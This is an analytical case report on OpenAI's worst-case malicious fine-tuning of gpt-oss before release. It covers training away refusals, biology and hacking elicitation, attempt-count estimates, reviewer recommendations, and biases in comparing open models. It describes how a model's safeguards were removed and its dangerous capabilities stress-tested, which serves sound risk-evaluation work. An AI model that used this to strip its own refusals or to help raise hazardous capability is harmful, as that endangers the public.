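
Shah and colleagues recommend that the people testing a developer's safeguards work separately from those who built them, to reduce shared blind spots. The same precaution makes sense for expert tests before an open release. A second team might discover that a failure the first team accepted as real was spurious, or find a demonstration that works much better. METR recommends asking another team to try to improve the score after an evaluation, and later comparing the projected abilities with actual performance. For an open-weight model, the second team should finish its work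 before the weights are published.

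## A case report: OpenAI's worst-case tests before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, it tried to build the most dangerous version that an outsider could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained models mostly scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", and the company went ahead with the release.

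### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect expert data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

Computing costs alone don't justify that last assumption. OpenAI gives the training time of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as 2.1 million H100 hours. At the $2.50 an hour assumed for ProLong, that would cost about $5.25 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumption is still plausible, but mainly because the attacker would also need the data, the know-how and money for failed runs.

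The budget is large compared with the $36,000 of computing used for ProLong. However, Wallace and colleagues did not state a time period, which an upper bound also needs.

### The biology run

Wallace and colleagues trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero and, with some tuning, did little harm to its general science scores.

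For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while reasoning and to answer questions from public and internal biology datasets. They also had o3 insert errors into published laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them, because early experiments had shown it was furthest behind experts at this task. They point out that a novice probably couldn't assemble some of these datasets, which makes the test more likely to overestimate what novices could do.

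They used four main tests. Most consist of harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (unwritten laboratory know-how) | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 | Above most individuals, below their consensus |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below |
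| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Lower | Within noise of all three | Above |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | Lower | Significantly higher | Below |

The other open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss, o3 is ahead on Tacit Knowledge too.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Refusals had the largest effect on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' 20%. An ordinary test would have given no information about the model's ability on those questions.

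OpenAI also tried majority voting on the Tacit Knowledge questions, but it did not help. A person who can recognise a good answer might still gain from repeated attempts.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio still judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

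### The hacking run

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, the kind of puzzle used in Cybench. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. They used high-school, college and uncategorised challenges for training, and kept the professional ones for the final test.

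This training barely helped. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts the final model three points below o3. The two changes that had helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding browsing, could do little here. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

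Wallace and colleagues then tried other methods, none of which added more than four points. In one, they trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3. In another, the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose one. The first experiment is informative because it tested distillation from a teacher that outsiders did not have. But it used one teacher and a fairly small set of challenges, and DeepSeek's success with R1 shows how much a better teacher and more data can achieve.

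They also estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges if one success per challenge were enough. They fitted this formula to the results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 400 attempts are equivalent to only 20 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

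Wallace and colleagues think that needing 367 attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but that a well-funded attacker could make that many against a private copy of a program. At the $10 that AISI paid for a long attempt at a hacking task, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, a tiny part of the assumed budget. For attacks on software that people can copy, the estimate is therefore more worrying than reassuring.

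The hardest hacking tests used five simulated networks, in which the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model, including o3, solved any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models had some success with hints, but OpenAI reports in the model card that none did.

The observed success rate of zero is also less certain than it looks, because OpenAI ran only 30 trials of each test. If the trials are independent, 30 failures in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 9.5% on a given network. At 9.5%, someone who tried 12 times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. If the success rate is the same on all five networks, the 150 failures together lower the upper limit to about 2% and the chance of at least one success in 12 tries to about 21%.

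The reasons for failure matter more for an upper bound. Most of the common ones had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues infer that they could not expect hacking-specific training to help much, since the model had already had extensive general training as an agent.

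That explains the small gain, but it also suggests the bound is fragile. Many of these failures would count as spurious under METR's guidelines. A later retrofit that made gpt-oss a more persistent and better organised agent could raise its hacking score without teaching it any hacking. OpenAI writes in the model card that its capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

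### What each proxy stood in for

OpenAI's tests involved three different proxies, which are easy to confuse.

| System tested | What it stood in for |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss after MFT | The most dangerous version of gpt-oss that an outsider could train |
| o3 without refusals | The most that misusers could get from closed models |
| Perplexity Deep Research | DeepSeek R1 with browsing added by someone else |

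Only the fine-tuned gpt-oss was a proxy for future retrofits of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also call the version of o3 without refusals an "upper-bound proxy", but they mean a bound on what people could get from closed models by tricking them into answering or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. It would have been a poor limit on what gpt-oss could become, because OpenAI's own first attempt at fine-tuning gpt-oss beat it by a point on Tacit Knowledge and matched it on average in SecureBio's tests.

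For hacking they used the ordinary version of o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

o3 also had a part in the argument about absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a version of gpt-oss that is weaker than o3 should be below High too. This reasoning is sound if the judgement about o3 was right and the tests cover the abilities that matter. But o3 was not far below the line in biology. METR notes that it had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent, released three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology. A retrofit would not have needed to improve on o3 by much before the comparison stopped being reassuring.

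### How comparison models can distort marginal risk

To assess the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had to estimate what people could already do with open models. It did not fine-tune the rival models for biology or hacking, so it compared the worst case for gpt-oss with something closer to the rivals' ordinary performance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is.

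Perplexity Deep Research could introduce the opposite error. Wallace and colleagues used it to estimate how much browsing would help an open model. Perplexity's public statements implied that the product was DeepSeek R1 with a browsing scaffold or further training. But Perplexity is a search company, and if its search tools are much better than anything an ordinary user could connect to R1, the product's results overstate the open model's abilities and make gpt-oss appear to add less than it does.

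Some invented scores illustrate the problem. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 and an untuned rival scores 54. The release appears to add six points, but it adds only one if the same training would have raised the rival to 59. Now suppose the developer instead compares gpt-oss with a commercial search product built on the rival, which scores 61. The release appears to add nothing, but it adds four points if the best version outsiders could build from the rival would score only 56.

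These errors may partly cancel out, but the published results don't show whether they do. A cautious developer should prefer the first kind of error, because leaving rivals untuned can delay a harmless release, while overrating a rival can make a harmful release look acceptable. The developer could also report both comparisons, with the commercial product as the optimistic case.

OpenAI began testing with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open comparison, but other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking while the tests were under way. OpenAI concluded that those two models had caught up enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss earlier, the same scores would have meant a larger marginal risk.

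The later ICLR version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives more prominence to the conclusion about marginal risk. The original abstract ended with the statement that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model, while the ICLR abstract ends with the belief that the net new harm from the release is limited. Neither statement puts an upper limit on the absolute risk from later retrofits.

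### Virology questions for a model without vision

One of OpenAI's standard biology tests asks models to troubleshoot virology experiments, partly from images. gpt-oss cannot process images, so Wallace and colleagues used an updated version of the test from SecureBio and ran every model on only the questions that could be answered without a picture, 101 of the 322 in the final dataset.

This made the comparison between models fairer, but it left out the questions where a vision retrofit would matter most. A text-only model's score on questions that need no images helps measure its knowledge of virology, but not how much it would gain from added vision.

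The model card includes results on an older set of 350 questions, which OpenAI describes as multimodal. All the models scored above the human average of 40%. OpenAI doesn't explain there how gpt-oss, a text-only model, received the images, though it lists running a text-only version of the test among its responses to reviewers. If gpt-oss answered without the images, its score on that set was effectively a blind control.

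OpenAI could have roughly tested how much vision would help gpt-oss. It could have compared o3's scores on the other questions with and without the pictures, since o3 can process images and has similar knowledge. It could also have given the fine-tuned gpt-oss descriptions of the pictures written by experts. The paper reports neither test. InternVL3.5's vision version of the smaller gpt-oss model appeared the same month.

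### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method for testing gpt-oss before it ran the final experiments. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and example results from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had already gone through malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, on either elicitation or additional tests. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, and one of the other four. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11.

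Some of the changes directly affected the results. METR had asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the procedures with inserted errors. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA itself. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance, fixed it and reran all the models. ProtocolQA was the one test on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it probably mattered a lot in any decision about whether a model was High.

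METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore compare the fine-tuned model with o3 and with experts, but they cannot calculate how far its scores were from the level at which OpenAI would have held back the release.

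METR also points out that OpenAI's threat model does not cover a biology start-up that puts major effort into retraining gpt-oss and then shares the new weights. This is a serious omission for an upper bound, because someone with almost no money can download what a well-funded company has published. The relevant budget is therefore that of the richest group likely to share its work, whether or not that group means any harm. StepFun's vision model and Nvidia's UltraLong both came from companies with far more resources than a typical attacker.

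METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. The only change OpenAI asked for was to remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. METR states that its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI lists three urgent recommendations that it rejected:

- **Use best-of-N scaffolding in all the tests.** This is another name for best-of-k. OpenAI had tried something similar in some tests and expected little more from running it everywhere.
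- **Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds.** A reviewer thought it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
- **Combine open and closed models.** A reviewer proposed counting a closed model's refusals as zero and measuring how far an open model could fill the gaps. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would not be very informative.

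The first rejection weakens the upper bound most. A small gain in one set of tests is poor evidence about the others, because the effect of a scaffold varies so much between tasks and models. OpenAI's answer on combining models is reasonable for the tests it had, but those tests used harmless stand-in questions, all of which a strong closed model would answer. They therefore can't measure the advantage a real attacker could gain by putting harmless-looking questions to the closed model and sending only the rest to gpt-oss.

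Keeping ProtocolQA was also defensible, but gpt-oss did badly on it, which made it easier to conclude that the model was below High. The new TroubleshootingBench reduces this concern. OpenAI built it from 52 procedures that experts had used in their own labs and that were not available online. Every model scored below the experts' threshold of 36.4%.

### Where the estimate may be too low

Wallace and colleagues give three reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum ability. Their training data was fairly small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, without subagents, specialised security software or help from other language models. And they did not train the model on additional biological text, such as the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

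They have some indirect evidence on the last point. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources when training gpt-oss, but not when training o4-mini. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models performed about equally in biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little from more training on general biology text. But this comparison covers only the reduced data, not the hazardous documents that the filter removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood heavy fine-tuning, but a seven-figure budget would pay for far more training than they received.

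More recently, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering worked well in open protein models, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. This makes it harder to assume that filtered knowledge will stay out of a model, though the finding may not apply to a language model like gpt-oss, because protein models are small and train mostly on biological data.

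The comparison with rival models has other weaknesses. Some of the tests have margins of error several points wide, and the models used different scaffolds. Wallace and colleagues also mention that test scores don't measure how easy a model is to fine-tune and run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Inkling, a large open model from 2026, needs at least 600 gigabytes even when compressed. A weaker model that many more people can modify may add more risk than its scores suggest.

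### Since the release

No one seems to have published results from running OpenAI's biology and hacking tests on versions of gpt-oss that outsiders have modified. Doing this properly would be hard because OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights and has kept the Tacit Knowledge questions private to prevent models from training on them. Outsiders have added abilities to gpt-oss, including vision, but it is unknown whether any of their versions has exceeded OpenAI's worst-case scores.

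o3 is now a dated point of comparison because better models have come out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in hacking. Outsiders who want to retrofit gpt-oss by distillation now have much stronger teachers than the forerunner of o3 that Wallace and colleagues used.

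They also have less reason to start from gpt-oss. It scored 14.9% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, while GLM-5.2, a larger model published ten months later, scored 40.1% on the text-only questions, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Someone with enough computing power to run GLM-5.2 would get further by downloading it than by improving gpt-oss. At least for such people, a claim limited to the first ten or twelve months would therefore have covered most of the period in which a gpt-oss retrofit could add much to what was already public.

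Other developers have been slow to publish similar tests, and gpt-oss was the only case that Casper and colleagues knew of. The nearest later example is Inkling, which the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities". The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

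The model card gives few details of the fine-tuning study. Thinking Machines Lab says it used versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate hidden ability in hacking and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't publish the scores. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same procedure and conclusion for the smaller model. Suppressing refusals corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's method. If Thinking Machines Lab did not also train the models to be better at the dangerous tasks, its study was a weaker proxy than OpenAI's.

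Inkling already takes images and sound and has a context window of up to a million tokens, so the company could test those abilities directly instead of using a proxy to estimate what an adapter or a context extension might add. The company says it also considered whether these features made harmful abilities easier to use.

By November 2026, at least one group had recommended making such tests standard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release. It also recommends that developers consider a wider range of changes than OpenAI tried, including merging a model with others.

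Thinking Machines Lab has since added a stage before the release of the weights. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the new model would first be available only through the company's own service, with the weights to follow about a week later if outside testing was complete. Customers could fine-tune the model during that time but could not download the results. A developer that kept this stage open for several months could see which retrofits people build and test the best ones before deciding whether to publish the weights.
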